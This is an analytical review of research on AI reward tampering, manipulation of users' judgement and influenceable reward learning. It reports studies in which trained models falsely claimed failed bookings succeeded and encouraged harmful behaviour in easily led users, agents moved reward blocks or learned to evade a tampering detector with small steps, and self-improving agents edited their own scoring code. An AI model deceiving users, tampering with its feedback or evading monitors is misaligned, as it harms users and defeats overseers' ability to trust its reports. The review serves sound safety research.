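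The proposal depends on what counts as manipulation. A doctor who explains a diagnosis, a friend who argues for a different career, and a swindler all change what someone wants. If all three are manipulating, an assistant could never usefully tell its user anything. If only the swindler is, we need to know what distinguishes him from the others.

*Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) offers a test that could help. By its definition, a conversation with an AI disempowers someone to the extent that it makes their beliefs less accurate, their value judgements less true to their own values, or their actions less in line with those values. A change in behaviour alone is not enough. In the paper's example, a person is deciding whether to support a development that would clear a forest. An AI could persuade them that the forest is degraded scrubland when it contains endangered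 species, pressure them into putting economic needs above the environment, or draft a public comment for them that doesn't express their position.

The test works well when an AI informs someone. Telling the person about the endangered species makes their beliefs more accurate, even if it reverses their decision. The test is less useful for persuasion. If an AI argues that jobs matter more than forests and the person comes to agree, the facts about the forest can't show whether the new judgement is authentic. Sharma and colleagues think people have to discover their values for themselves, which leaves open how much an assistant may help them do so.

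### Asking a parent

Another approach is to ask whether the agent can steer what it learns, which avoids the word "manipulation". *Pitfalls of learning a reward function online* (Armstrong, Leike et al., 2020) studies agents that learn their reward function while trying to maximise it. It defines a *learning process* as a rule that assigns a probability to each candidate reward function, given everything the agent has done and observed.

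The process is *uninfluenceable* if the right reward function depends only on what the world is like, so that the agent's actions can reveal it but not change it. Formally, there must be a fixed rule P(*R* | *μ*), which gives the probability of each reward function *R* in each possible world *μ*, such that after any history *h*

P(*R* | *h*) = Σ P(*R* | *μ*) × P(*μ* | *h*),

where the sum runs over the possible worlds. The process is *riggable* if the agent's choice of plan can change the average of the reward functions it expects to end up with, weighted by their probabilities.

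Their example is a child who will become either a banker or a doctor and settles the question by asking one parent. Success is easier in banking, so the banker's reward function pays 10 and the doctor's pays 1. The type of process depends on what the child believes about the parents:

| What the child believes | What the choice of parent can change | Type of process |
|---|---|---|
| The parents agree, and either answer is equally likely | Nothing | Uninfluenceable |
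| Each parent's answer is an independent coin flip | The answer, but not its probability | Influenceable but not riggable |
| The mother will say "banker" and the father "doctor" | The answer and its probability | Riggable |

In the last case, a child who maximises reward asks the mother and gets 10. If asking her loses the child 1 point whichever career is right, the child still asks her, because 10 − 1 = 9 is more than the 1 point available after asking the father. The child accepts the loss to get an answer that makes the goal easier. But asking the father would score higher under either career's reward function. The banker's gives 10 for asking him and 9 for asking her, and the doctor's gives 1 for asking him and 0 for asking her.

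An agent can also rig the process by not asking. In a small gridworld version, both parents are certain to say "doctor", but an agent that has asked neither treats the two careers as equally likely. It takes the banker's money without asking and counts its reward as half of 10, minus 0.1 for the step, or 4.9. By the standard both parents would have given, the reward is −0.1. An assistant that avoids asking its user a question because it can predict an unwelcome answer would be rigging the process in the same way.

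Every uninfluenceable process is unriggable, but the converse holds only in a weaker form. Armstrong and colleagues prove that for any unriggable process, one can construct an uninfluenceable process with the same average reward function after every complete history, if the set of possible worlds is large enough. The two processes lead to the same behaviour, but their individual reward functions may differ. In the coin-flip case, the construction can include a reward function that neither parent would recognise, such as 1.5 times the banker reward minus 0.5 times the doctor reward.

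Making the process unriggable therefore gives little protection. Suppose a coin toss decides whether an agent plays white or black at chess, and the agent is meant to be rewarded for winning. Before the toss, it can reverse the rule so that it is rewarded when its opponent wins. The chance that it will want white to win is one half either way, so the process isn't riggable, but the agent will reverse the rule because losing on purpose is easier than winning.

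Armstrong and colleagues show that any learning process can be made uninfluenceable with a counterfactual. Suppose we tell an agent to maximise whatever reward function someone writes in an envelope an hour from now. The agent can then write its own. If we instead tell it to maximise what someone *would have* written had we never switched it on, writing in the envelope doesn't change its goal.

The boundary is sharp for human judges if the measurement is defined as what a person would have said without the agent's influence. An action that reveals this answer is part of the measurement, and the agent can't change the answer by influencing the person now. But a user who learns something from her assistant and changes her mind for good reasons can't then correct the assistant, because her new opinion isn't what she would have said without it. Letting her do so would mean letting people modify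 the process while it runs, and Armstrong and colleagues warn that such a process is almost certainly riggable.

### Bob and Diana

The envelope assumes that one answer is the right one to preserve. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) examines what happens when a person's judgement changes over time and an AI can affect the change. Its model, the *dynamic reward Markov decision process*, extends the standard one with a variable θ for the person's cognitive state, which includes any preferences, beliefs and moods that affect how they evaluate things. Each action can change both the outside world and θ. Each value of θ has its own reward function, so the same event can be good under one value and bad under another.

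In the main example, an AI can show Bob conspiracy theories or do nothing. In his natural state, Bob rates being shown them −100 and being left alone 10. Seeing them turns him into a conspiracy theorist, who rates seeing more 100 and being left alone −100. If the AI then leaves him alone, he returns to his natural state.

An AI that maximises Bob's reward as he feels it at each step will leave him alone if there are only two steps, since 10 + 10 is more than −100 + 100. With three steps, it will convert him, because −100 + 100 + 100 is more than 30, and Bob will be delighted by the end. No policy is best under both of his reward functions, so somebody has to decide which to use.

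Carroll and colleagues argue that treating Bob's mind as part of the world, like the weather, and using a single reward function that takes his mind as an input doesn't avoid the decision, because someone still has to choose how the function scores a moment on which Bob's different states disagree. The obvious choice is to use his state at that moment, but this leads the AI to convert him.

They compare eight objectives and find a fault in each:

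| Objective | Whose judgement counts | Fault |
|---|---|---|
| Real-time reward | The person's at each moment | Rewards the AI for making the person easier to satisfy |
| Final reward | The person's at the end, applied to everything before | Ignores earlier objections, so converting Bob pays even in one step |
| Initial reward | The person's at the start | Can lock in early preferences or make the later person miserable |
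| Natural shifts reward | The person's as it would have developed without the AI | Gives up on helping the person improve on that course, and can still reward harmful influence |
| Constrained real-time reward | The person's at each moment, if it develops as it would have without the AI | May allow the AI to do little or nothing |
| Myopic reward | The person's now, looking one step ahead | Makes the AI less capable and still rewards clickbait |
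| Privileged reward | One state that the designer considers correct | Requires a moral choice and can still push the person out of that state |
| ParetoUD | All the states the person could reach, each of which must find the AI at least as good as inaction | Often leaves inaction as the only option |

(ParetoUD also rules out any policy that another acceptable policy could improve on for one state without loss to the rest.)

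Judging by the person's initial preferences, as Kumar's proposal suggests, doesn't remove the AI's reason to change the person. Carroll and colleagues adapt a case from the philosopher Derek Parfit. Derek's greatest ambition is to be a poet, even though it wouldn't make him happy. If his assistant encourages him, he will become one and hate it. An AI that serves Derek's initial preferences will push him to become a poet and remain one. His preferences change as a result, although the AI never aims to change them.

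They also describe Diana, who is tired and scrolling on her phone. An AI trainer can nudge her to exercise, which she doesn't want. Once she has exercised, she is glad and wants more nudges. The model of Diana is mathematically identical to the model of Bob, with the same states, actions and rewards. If it is right to nudge Diana and leave Bob alone, no general formula applied to the model can give the right answer for both.

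Carroll and colleagues acknowledge that this result depends partly on how little the model includes. A fuller model could include the accuracy of Bob's beliefs, which falls if the conspiracy theories are false, while Diana's beliefs need not change. Sharma's test would then distinguish the two cases. But more facts of this kind wouldn't settle Derek's case, because he can fully understand what a poet's life would be like and still evaluate it differently once he is living it.

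### What happens when models train on ratings

Researchers can simulate raters to study how a model learns to influence them. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (2024), Williams, Carroll and colleagues trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct on ratings from other language models playing users. In one setting, the user asks for a booking, the booking tool fails, and the user can't see the failure. The trained model learned to say the booking had succeeded. In a setting modelled on therapy, it learned to encourage harmful behaviour in users whose descriptions suggested they were easily led. It did this even when they were only 2 percent of users, and it behaved normally with the rest.

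The booking case is easy to classify. The user wanted a ticket and doesn't have one, so her rating is wrong, like the reading of a barometer under a dome. A third setting, in which the user is unsure whether to try something harmful such as smoking, is harder. The model learned to leave out the drawbacks, and simulated users who went ahead had a good experience and gave higher ratings afterwards. Those ratings accurately reported how the users felt. Williams and colleagues call this set-up unrealistic, but it isolates the problem, since the model raised the score by turning the user into someone pleased with its advice.

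Developers also train models on ratings from real users. In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) describe an experiment at Meta with the heart emoji users can add to a chatbot's messages. They trained a model to predict which messages would get a heart, then used its predictions as a reward, alongside rewards for helpfulness and safety, for versions of Llama 3 with 70 billion parameters. They randomly assigned users to one of three versions, each of which answered at least a million prompts. Compared with the version with no reward for hearts, a small weight on hearts raised the rate of heart reactions by 9.7 percent and a larger weight raised it by 28 percent. The trained models' scores for helpfulness and safety fell.

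The most visible change was a more positive, bubbly tone, which users may like for its own sake. When training pushed too hard for hearts, models also began adding endings such as "Bye! Sending Love!" Users often leave a heart as they end a conversation, so a farewell may prompt one without improving the answer. The 28 percent could combine both effects. Unlike in the survey example, nobody knows what the users would have done if the model had only improved its answers.

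Sharma and colleagues looked for signs that conversations with Claude, Anthropic's model, were distorting users' judgement. They ran an automated classifier on 1.5 million conversations, and on more than 500,000 others that users had rated with a thumbs up or down. Fewer than one conversation in a thousand had severe potential to distort the user's view of reality. In the rated set, conversations with moderate or severe potential for any of the three kinds of distortion they classified got a larger share of thumbs up than average.

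Among users who seemed to have been affected already, ratings were above average when the user appeared to have adopted a false belief because of the model. They were well below average when the user had acted on the model's advice against their own values, or had made a value judgement that wasn't really theirs. Sharma and colleagues attribute the low ratings to the regret these users often expressed. In one group of about 50 cases, some users had sent messages the model drafted and then said things like "it wasn't me".

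This suggests that people can sometimes detect faults in their own judgement, but are least likely to detect a false belief, because anyone who noticed it was false would stop holding it. The study can't show that the model's influence raised the ratings. Each rating covered a whole conversation, and nobody knows how the same users would have rated a different reply. The users may simply enjoy agreement, in which case the ratings are accurate reports of a satisfaction that isn't good for them.

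Training on human preferences doesn't necessarily amplify the problem. Sharma and colleagues wrote 360 prompts designed to draw out disempowering replies, sampled 32 replies to each from Claude Sonnet 4.5, and used a preference model to select the highest-scoring ones. A *preference model* predicts which replies people would prefer, and developers use it to supply reward. This one was trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless replies. The selected replies were disempowering about as often as randomly chosen ones, so the model neither strongly favoured disempowering replies nor filtered them out.

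### Choosing a baseline

One could conclude that the boundary fails for human judges. A useful assistant changes what its user knows and wants, and the user's mind is both what the assistant should improve and what reports the improvement. A technician can compare a barometer's reading with the pressure outside it, but there may be nothing comparable outside a person to check their satisfaction against.

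That conclusion is too strong. The hidden survey question and the false booking both involve human judges, and we can tell that both produce bad readings because we have a *baseline*, a judgement that we treat as correct for comparison. The baseline is the answers to the full survey in the first case and the opinion of a user who knows that the booking failed in the second. An effect on the rating counts as an improvement to the extent that the baseline judgement would also rise, and the rest is measurement error.

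The verdict depends on which baseline we use. If we use Diana's judgement from before the nudge, the trainer has corrupted her later approval, but if we use her judgement from afterwards, the trainer has helped her see what she was missing. Both verdicts can be precise and free of borderline cases, and observing Diana further won't show which baseline to use.

The baseline that seems the most neutral is what the person would have thought if the AI had done nothing. Carroll and colleagues say a policy influences someone if it changes the probabilities of the cognitive states they pass through, compared with inaction. Under this definition, a true explanation counts as influence just as much as a lie, and silence doesn't count even when the AI could correct someone's mistake with a sentence. It also isn't always clear what inaction means. A recommender system has to show something, and Carroll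 and colleagues admit that their choice of ordinary news as its default is somewhat arbitrary.

Armstrong's counterfactual requires a similar choice. In the gridworld, the researchers made the process uninfluenceable by defining the right career as the one the mother would name. If they had chosen the father instead, the right career would have been different whenever the parents disagreed. The mathematics guarantees that the agent can't influence the answer, but it doesn't determine whose answer to use.

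Idealised preferences seem to avoid the choice, since they belong to the person and not to the designer, but Carroll and colleagues doubt that anyone could find them. A designer would have to either infer a person's real preferences from biased answers, which requires assumptions about the biases, or put the person in ideal conditions for judging, which some philosophers take to include knowing everything. The boundary could still exist even if nobody could learn it. But Carroll and colleagues also doubt that a person's changing preferences have a single true set behind them. Derek's case supports this second doubt, because giving him more information doesn't obviously make the poet and the man who wants to be a poet agree.

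So the boundary can still be drawn for human judges, but only after someone makes a moral choice about which judgement to respect. That choice is often easy. Hardly anyone would defend a baseline on which the user with no ticket is right to be satisfied, and Carroll and colleagues point out that people help each other acceptably without a theory of changing selves. The choice gets harder the more the influence changes what the person cares about, rather than giving them false beliefs.

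Letting the person choose the baseline doesn't always help. In another of Carroll's examples, Alice asks her assistant to help her eat well and to refuse any later request for unhealthy food. Later, she tells it to forget what she said and order fast food. Alice has now chosen two baselines, so an assistant trying to respect her choice would have to decide whether her earlier or later self was entitled to make it.

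## Whether an outside observer can identify tampering from what an agent does

Even when everyone agrees whose judgement should count, somebody has to work out whether an agent has interfered with it, and they may see only what the agent did and what happened next. A test that didn't depend on anyone's intentions would help, since an AI's motives are hard to establish.

Most attempts to identify tampering from behaviour can ignore whether the agent meant to falsify the reading, but they rely on what the designer meant the equipment to do. Similarly, the police can use a speed camera to catch drivers who did not know they were speeding, but somebody has to have set a speed limit.

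### The value written and the value read

REALab, the simulator in which an agent collects apples and can push the blocks that store its reward, was an early attempt to measure tampering directly. Kumar and colleagues based it on a formal model called the *corrupt feedback Markov decision process*. At each step the agent takes an action Aₜ in state Sₜ and also submits a query Kₜ, such as "how good is this action?" or "what would you do here?" A *feedback function* δ gives the true answer:

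Dₜ₊₁ = δ(Sₜ, Kₜ).

The agent may receive something else:

D̃ₜ₊₁ = *c*(Sₜ₊₁, Kₜ, Dₜ₊₁).

Here *c* is the *corruption function*. It depends on the new state because the agent's action may have disturbed something that carries the answer. If *c* always returns the answer unchanged, feedback is secure, as in the standard model. The experimenters judge the agent by a separate true reward, *r*(Sₜ, Aₜ), which the agent can't influence.

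In REALab, the simulated physics of the blocks determines the corruption function, so nobody has to write it down. Suppose one block stands at position 0, and the simulator records a reward of 1 by placing the other at position 1. If the agent drags the first block to −50, the distance between them, which is read as the reward, becomes 51. The simulator still places the second block relative to the first one's original position, so the next reward of 1 also reads as 51. Kumar and colleagues measure corruption as the difference between the value written and the value next read, which is 50 here.

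The measure is exact and doesn't require a theory of the agent's motives, but it has to cover every part of the channel. In REALab, other blocks can carry information to the program that supplies the feedback. If the agent moves those blocks, the program calculates the wrong reward, and that reward reaches the agent unaltered. An observer who checked only the last pair of blocks would therefore find no discrepancy.

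The program receives the agent's observations, so its information about the room also depends on where the agent looks. An agent could therefore get a false reward by looking away from something, without creating a gap at any block. The pressurised dome has the same effect on a barometer, which correctly reports the pressure inside the dome instead of the pressure of the air it was meant to measure.

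### Accidents and incentives

Kumar and colleagues describe three agents in a room of small apples worth 1 each. Standing on a sensor unlocks a door to a large apple, which is worth 10 and ends the episode.

The first agent, which learned from rewards, went straight to the blocks and carried them around, ignoring the apples. The second learned to imitate a skilled demonstrator, reading the demonstrator's actions from the blocks. In theory it could have made the demonstrator easier to imitate by fixing the blocks in one position, but it gathered apples and left the blocks alone. The third received *value advice*, an estimate of how good each action would be in the long run, and took the action rated best at each step. It gathered apples until its route brought it close to a block, then picked the block up.

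In *Avoiding Tampering Incentives in Deep RL via Decoupled Approval*, Uesato, Kumar and colleagues (2020) measured how often such agents tampered. They counted an episode as tampering if the gap between the written and read values exceeded 10 at any point. Their *approval* agents resemble the one that received value advice.

| Agent | Episodes counted as tampering | Average true return |
|---|---|---|
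| Learns from true rewards that bypass the blocks | 6% | 14.8 |
| Learns from rewards read from the blocks | 78% | 1.0 |
| Same, with a penalty for detected tampering | 84% | 1.2 |
| Approval (Q-learning) | 26% | 9.5 |
| Decoupled approval (Q-learning) | 12% | 11.9 |
| Approval (policy gradient) | 18% | 13.4 |
| Decoupled approval (policy gradient) | 6% | 13.7 |

The agent in the first row had nothing to gain from disturbing the blocks, since its rewards didn't pass through them. It still "tampered" in 6 percent of episodes, presumably by bumping into them on its way to the apples. The measure counts any disturbance of the channel as tampering, whatever the reason.

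The decoupled agents help to distinguish accidental tampering from tampering that the agent has an incentive to do. An ordinary approval agent asks about the action it is taking and reads the answer afterwards. If the action moves a block and this inflates the answer, the inflated answer counts in that action's favour. A decoupled agent asks about a second action, which it draws independently from the same policy. The inflated answer then favours the second action, which did not cause the inflation. If the corruption adds the same amount whichever action the agent asks about, no action gains from tampering on average.

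In the Q-learning version, decoupling cut the rate of flagged episodes from 26 to 12 percent. Since the main change was to remove the reward for moving blocks, this is good evidence that the incentive caused many of the disturbances. But if ordinary approval agents have accidents in 6 percent of episodes, as the agent with true rewards does, then nearly a quarter of their flagged episodes are accidents, and an observer can't tell from the rates which ones.

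Uesato and colleagues also trained a neural network to recognise tampering from labelled examples. It caught every episode with tampering by a reward-learning agent it hadn't seen before. They then used the network to train an agent, penalising the agent according to the estimated probability of tampering and ending the episode if that probability passed one half. The agent eventually learned to move the blocks in small, alternating steps, and it tampered without triggering the cut-off in 46 percent of episodes. The definition of tampering hadn't changed, but the detector that worked on one agent failed on another that was learning to avoid its penalties.

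### A well-posed problem without a dividing line

Kumar and colleagues conclude that the tampering problem is "well-posed", meaning that researchers can study it formally and experimentally. Yet they say they have no principled way to distinguish an agent that actively tampers from one that fails to preserve the conditions its feedback depends on.

The difficulty also arises when the agent's behavior is deliberate. The pressure agent might also maintain the weather station, where leaves sometimes block the tube connecting the barometer to the open air. It could clear the tube promptly when the blockage makes the reading too low, but delay when the blockage makes the reading too high. The agent would never touch the barometer to raise a reading, and each delay would look like ordinary neglect, but the delays would keep the readings high.

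An observer could test whether the agent selectively neglects blockages that raise the reading by comparing how it treats many blockages, or by rewarding it for low readings and seeing whether it starts to neglect blockages that lower them. Kenton's group tested the mouse on ice in the same way, by changing what its actions achieved. But an agent that neglects every blockage equally also lets false readings through. To say whether this is tampering, the observer needs to know whether clearing the tube was part of the agent's job.

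The two claims are compatible because the problem that Kumar and colleagues call well-posed doesn't require a dividing line. The problem is to design an agent that pursues a given objective even though it can influence all the feedback about it. They judge success mainly by the true return, which an agent can earn whether or not anyone has classified its actions.

This works in REALab because a programmer wrote the true reward. Kumar and colleagues also imagine an AI that runs a trading firm and alters the program that calculates the firm's profit. If the books show a million dollars in assets that would sell for only ten dollars, selling everything would reveal the tampering. But the firm's assets are hard to sell, so frequent checks would be expensive, and the firm could lose a lot of money before anyone noticed.

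### Changing a function and changing its outputs

Everitt's group treats tampering with the reward function as a separate category, but Kumar and colleagues argue that, for their purposes, altering the function is no different from altering its outputs one at a time. Suppose one agent edits its reward program to always return 100, while another leaves the program alone and replaces every output with 100. If the agents otherwise face the same situation, they receive identical feedback, and a learning algorithm that receives only this feedback will respond to both in the same way. The corruption function can represent either case, as long as the state records whatever the agent changed. Moving one of REALab's two blocks has a lasting effect because the state records the change.

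The equivalence applies to the feedback the agent receives. An engineer who can read the program will see a difference and will need to repair different things depending on the method. The two methods might also produce the same feedback in every situation so far but different feedback in a new one, for example if the second agent can't reach the output there. If other people or programs can read the reward function, changing it may affect them in ways that changing its outputs doesn't.

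However, Kumar's argument identifies a real limit for an observer who has only a log of readings. Many different interventions can produce the same log, so the observer may be able to tell that the readings are false but not where in the channel they became false.

### Actions that come with a label

Other experimenters avoid the classification problem by giving the agent a separate action and calling it tampering. Metoyer (2026), in *Satisfied, Not Solving*, studied simulated agents with "needs" to see new views, pick things up and open doors. These three needs build up over time, and each starts an episode at 0.5. The agent's *drive* is the sum of the squares of its needs, so it starts at 0.75. At each step the agent gets a reward equal to the fall in its drive, plus a further reward for completing its task. In the main task, it must pick up a key, unlock a door and reach a goal. The action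 that Metoyer calls tampering sets all three needs to zero.

Agents solved the main task in 71 of 80 training runs without this action and in 2 of 80 with it. They solved a second task in 20 of 20 runs without it and in 0 of 20 with it.

The result is surprising because the agents had no reason to give up the task. If D₀ is the drive at the start and D_T the drive at the end, the rewards for relieving needs add up to

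(D₀ − D₁) + (D₁ − D₂) + … + (D_T₋₁ − D_T) = D₀ − D_T,

which can't exceed 0.75 however often the agent resets its needs. (Discounting later rewards doesn't raise this limit.) Completing the task earns more. Metoyer checked 200 layouts of each task and found, for every one, a plan that used the reset once or twice, completed the task and earned at least 1.46. So the best plan involves tampering, but it also involves doing the job, and the agents failed to learn it.

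Metoyer warns against concluding that the failed agents preferred tampering to working. All 80 runs of the main task with the reset met the definition of a "tamperer", which was at least one reset per episode, but their episodes lasted more than 600 steps on average. An agent choosing among its seven actions at random would use the reset about 91 times in a full episode of 640 steps. The trained agents' choices remained close to random, and in one version of the experiment they used the reset on only 6.1 percent of steps, less than half the rate expected by chance.

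In another version, the agents chose this action on 9.6 percent of steps when it reset their needs and on 8.1 percent when it did nothing. An observer who saw only how often they chose it could hardly tell the two groups apart. The action counted as tampering because it reset the needs and because Metoyer had decided that the agent should relieve them by other means.

The label also doesn't distinguish harmful from harmless tampering. When each reset carried a penalty of 0.1, agents solved the main task in all 20 runs, but in 7 of those runs they averaged at least one reset per episode.

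Metoyer also distinguishes tampering from "farming", in which an agent repeatedly drops a key and picks it up again to relieve the same need. Both lower a need without advancing the task, but farming works through events in the simulated room, whereas the reset changes the agent's needs directly. The distinction is clear in the code because Metoyer wrote separate rules for the two. If a designer had described the needs as part of the room, the reset would be another useful object in it.

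### One environment, two labels

Researchers who study the same environment can also label it differently. In the watering task that Çağatan and Zhao gave to language models, an agent can make every tomato look watered by standing on a particular tile. *AI Safety Gridworlds* (Leike, Martic and colleagues, 2017), which introduced the original task, classifies it as "reward gaming", while Çağatan and Zhao classify it as "Observation/Reward Tampering". The researchers agree about the grid, the tile and the two reward functions, so no experiment on the environment could settle which label is right. Each label fits a different object, as with Everitt's fake diamonds.

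Both groups can measure the gap between the observed reward and a hidden score. Leike and colleagues wrote this score separately for each environment to represent what they wanted the agent to do. They say the score doesn't necessarily carry over to other examples of the same problem, and that finding one that does is mostly an open question. The hidden score gives an objective answer within one environment because it records the designers' judgement about that environment.

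Even a good hidden score can mislead an observer, because an agent may leave an off-switch alone without knowing what it is. In one environment, the agent's path crosses a tile that shuts it down half the time, and it can disable the shutdown by stepping on a button. The model Qwen3-235B-Thinking got a hidden score of 41.27, about the highest possible, with an observed reward of only −1.64. It appeared to accept interruption as the designers wanted, but its written reasoning showed that it had mistaken the tile for something to collect. After being shut down, it concluded that the item "must have been picked up".

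An observer can also make the opposite mistake and see exploitation where the agent is uncertain about the task. In a race where the agent should complete laps but can earn reward by moving back and forth over one tile, Qwen3-235B-Instruct had a hidden score of −9.06. Its score rose to 21.96 when Çağatan and Zhao told it to complete laps, so some of the apparent exploitation was uncertainty about the task. But the Thinking model reached 48.42 without that instruction, so missing instructions don't explain the whole failure.

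Experiments with labelled actions can show whether a certain kind of agent uses an opportunity to tamper, and whether a penalty or a different training method changes that. They can't show that the label identifies a single kind of action outside the experiments. Uuk, Koivula and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI*, asked a similar question about 19 studies of AI systems from before mid-2025, namely whether each evaluation measures what it is supposed to measure. They rated the evidence for reward hacking "weakly plausible", which is a rating of the quality and direction of the evidence, not of how likely the problem is. None of the 19 studies scored highly on whether its results would carry over to real use.

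### Agents that rewrite their own scoring

Tampering is harder to identify in self-improving agents because nobody has separated tampering from legitimate actions in advance. These agents are meant to rewrite their own harness repeatedly, including the scoring code, so changing that code isn't suspicious in itself.

In *Auditing Harness Tampering in Self-Improving Agents*, Wang, Zhang and Shao (2026) try to identify bad edits from the code alone. They classify each bad edit by its *functional role* and by the *obligation*, or condition, that it violates. The functional role is the part of the process where the failure occurs: running a version of the agent (execution), scoring it (evaluation), choosing which versions to keep (selection), storing results (recording), or passing material to later rounds (propagation). In one of their examples, an edit replaces the agent's measured accuracy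 with a perfect score just before saving it. The edit's role is recording, and it violates the obligation that a record should match what it represents.

Both classifications are supposed to depend only on observable differences between the harness before and after the edit. Neither refers to the model's intentions or to whether the edit helped it. But the seven obligations contain words that somebody has to interpret:

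| Obligation | What must be true | What the auditor has to know |
|---|---|---|
| Measurement validity | The measurement supports the stated conclusion about its named target | What the target is |
| Representational fidelity | A record matches the event, value or decision it represents | What the record is meant to represent |
| Procedural integrity | The edit follows the procedure that governs the computation | Which procedure applies |
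| Authorization and access | The action stays within the permitted boundary | What is permitted |
| Protected artifact and state integrity | A protected object keeps its required contents | What is protected |
| Provenance and source attribution | A result is linked to the correct run, source and version | Which source is the correct one |
| Required-set completeness | Every required item is present | Which items are required |

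Suppose a harness scores an agent on 50 tasks. The agent solves 30, fails 10 and times out on 10. An edit then removes the timed-out tasks before the score is calculated, which raises it from 60 to 75 percent. If timeouts are supposed to count as failures, the edit violates the completeness obligation. If an overloaded server caused the timeouts, and the rules exclude tasks that the server interrupts, the edit corrects a mistake. The edited lines could be identical in both cases.

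Wang, Zhang and Shao could fairly reply that the rules are often visible. A comment in the old code, a variable name or the test instructions may show how to treat a timeout, and the auditor can compare the edit with them without interviewing the designer. But the old code shows the designer's intent only where the designer got it right and didn't want it changed. A self-improving agent is supposed to change some of that code, so an auditor can't treat every departure from the old harness as a violation.

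The obligations therefore state the designer's intentions as rules, which an observer can apply without knowing the agent's intentions. Representational fidelity comes closest to a test that needs no designer, because checking it often requires only comparing a calculated value with a stored one, much as REALab compares what the simulator writes with what the agent reads. But someone still has to specify that the stored number is a record of the calculated one and not, for example, a default value or a target for the next round.

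### How well auditors apply the rules

Wang, Zhang and Shao tested auditors on edits with known labels. They took real changes from three self-improving systems and had a language model, GPT 5.6 Sol, insert one to five pairs of edits into each. The two edits in a pair went in the same place and had the same apparent purpose, but only one violated an obligation. An auditor who only recognised the model's coding style, or who suspected every edit to a sensitive file, would therefore do badly.

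The best auditor, Claude Opus 5, correctly said whether an edit was tampering 90.4 percent of the time, compared with about 50 percent for guessing. It did much worse at explaining its verdicts, since it named the right obligation for only 49.5 percent of the tampered edits. Two versions of GPT 5.6 had the highest score among the general-purpose models, 52.3 percent. (Guessing gave 8 percent, and an edit that an auditor missed counted as wrong.)

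Part of the difference may come from overlap between the categories. An edit that saves a false score means the record no longer matches the result, but it may also depart from the required procedure. Two auditors could understand such an edit equally well and label it differently. Alternatively, the models may recognise tampering without reasoning about the obligations at all, perhaps from a general sense of what the harness is for.

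Qwen 3.5 9B, a small model that the researchers trained on similar examples, had almost the opposite profile. It named the right obligation for 50.7 percent of the tampered edits, slightly more than Claude Opus 5, but could barely tell which edits were tampering (53.5 percent accuracy). When it had to find the edits itself, it flagged 83.4 percent of the tampered ones and 81.2 percent of the harmless ones. Identifying the rule an edit might break and judging whether the edit breaks it are evidently different skills.

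The high accuracy shows that auditors can apply a boundary someone has already drawn. GPT 5.6 Sol was instructed to violate an obligation in one edit and respect it in the other. The labels came from those instructions, and people checked a subset. Claude Opus 5's score suggests that models from another company share much of Sol's understanding of these rules. But Sol wrote the edits to be clearly good or clearly bad, so they may not include many cases like the timeouts, where the answer depends on an unwritten rule.

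### Findings from real runs

Wang, Zhang and Shao then used GPT 5.6 Luna, a cheaper model, to audit the published records of five systems. Each rate is the share of iterations in which Luna found at least one case of tampering.

| System | Iterations with a finding | Average findings per iteration |
|---|---|---|
| ADAS | 84.6% | 1.12 |
| HyperAgents | 73.6% | 0.94 |
| DGM | 63.1% | 1.18 |
| ScientistOne | 29.6% | 0.31 |
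| AFlow | 18.3% | 0.18 |

(ScientistOne automates research and doesn't evolve its own harness, but its agents can change the files and settings they work with.)

These are one model's findings, not confirmed cases. In the earlier test on inserted edits, Luna found 74.9 percent of the tampering and wrongly flagged 6.3 percent of the harmless edits. Wang, Zhang and Shao also inspected a sample of its findings by hand, but they put the details in a supplement, and in the paper itself they give no error rate for real changes.

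A false-alarm rate of 6.3 percent can produce many false alarms when one iteration includes many edits. If each harmless edit had an independent 6.3 percent chance of being flagged, an iteration with *n* harmless edits would produce at least one false alarm with probability 1 − 0.937ⁿ, which is about 48 percent for ten edits and 73 percent for twenty. The true false-alarm rate is probably lower for ordinary edits, because the harmless ones in the test were designed to resemble tampering. Even so, systems that make larger changes could be flagged at higher rates partly because they trigger more false alarms. Luna also missed a quarter of the inserted tampering, so it probably missed some real cases.

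An average of 5.2 findings remained in the final best agents from HyperAgents, and 3.5 in those from DGM. Some had entered in the first ten iterations and remained until the end of runs lasting 80 to 100 iterations. If the findings are correct, a system can select a version partly because of a false score and then build on it for dozens of iterations. A later auditor who compared each change only with the version just before it would see the corrupted code as part of the existing harness.

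### When changing the test is part of the job

An observer can conclude little from seeing an agent change a measuring instrument. For example, programmers use tests to measure whether code works, but good programmers also write and correct the tests.

*Are Coding Agents Generating Over-Mocked Tests?* (2026) reports that 23 percent of the changes coding agents submitted added or modified test files, compared with 13 percent of other changes. *Merged, Not Measured* (2026) finds that of 1,259 changes agents made to improve a program's performance, 472 (37 percent) altered at least one test file. Most of those 472 added new test cases, and only three removed any. A monitor that flagged every change to a test would therefore raise alarms often, mostly about what looks like normal work.

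An observer also can't identify tampering from the kind of edit alone. Many of the test files that the coding agent Codex modified were stored copies of expected output, which it had regenerated. Replacing a stored copy is maintenance if the output was supposed to change, but it hides a fault if the output wasn't. To tell which it was, an observer has to know what the program should do.

Agents also tend to add *mocks*, which are simple stand-ins for parts of a program that a test would otherwise have to run. They did so in 36 percent of their changes to tests, compared with 26 percent for other changes. Like a barometer's calibration chamber, a mock replaces the real surroundings with artificial ones so that the tester can examine one component. This is good practice for testing whether the component works but misleading as a test of the whole program.

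Designers can avoid judging every edit by deciding in advance which code the agent may not change. *RewardHackingAgents* (Atinafu and Cohen, 2026) tested this with agents built on two small language models. The agents had to improve a machine-learning model, and they could edit the script that scored it. The experimenters kept an untouched copy of the script, logged which files each run opened, and compared the score the agent reported with the score from that copy.

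Atinafu and Cohen didn't treat a difference between the two scores as proof of tampering, because a control agent that changed nothing produced mismatches in 7 of 120 runs with one model and 4 of 120 with the other. They labelled these mismatches "inconclusive" and called a case evaluator tampering only if the scoring script had also changed. In about half of their runs, agents that were simply asked to improve the score tried to change how it was calculated or reported. When the experimenters took the score from the untouched copy instead, no run was compromised, although the typical run took 25 to 31 percent longer.

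*BenchShield* (2026) argues that most benchmarks for AI agents leave this kind of boundary "implicit in how tasks are packaged". It proposes stating the boundary in a form that a computer can check, then testing whether a particular run crossed it. An observer could then detect tampering without guessing the agent's motives, provided the designers had put the boundary in the right place.

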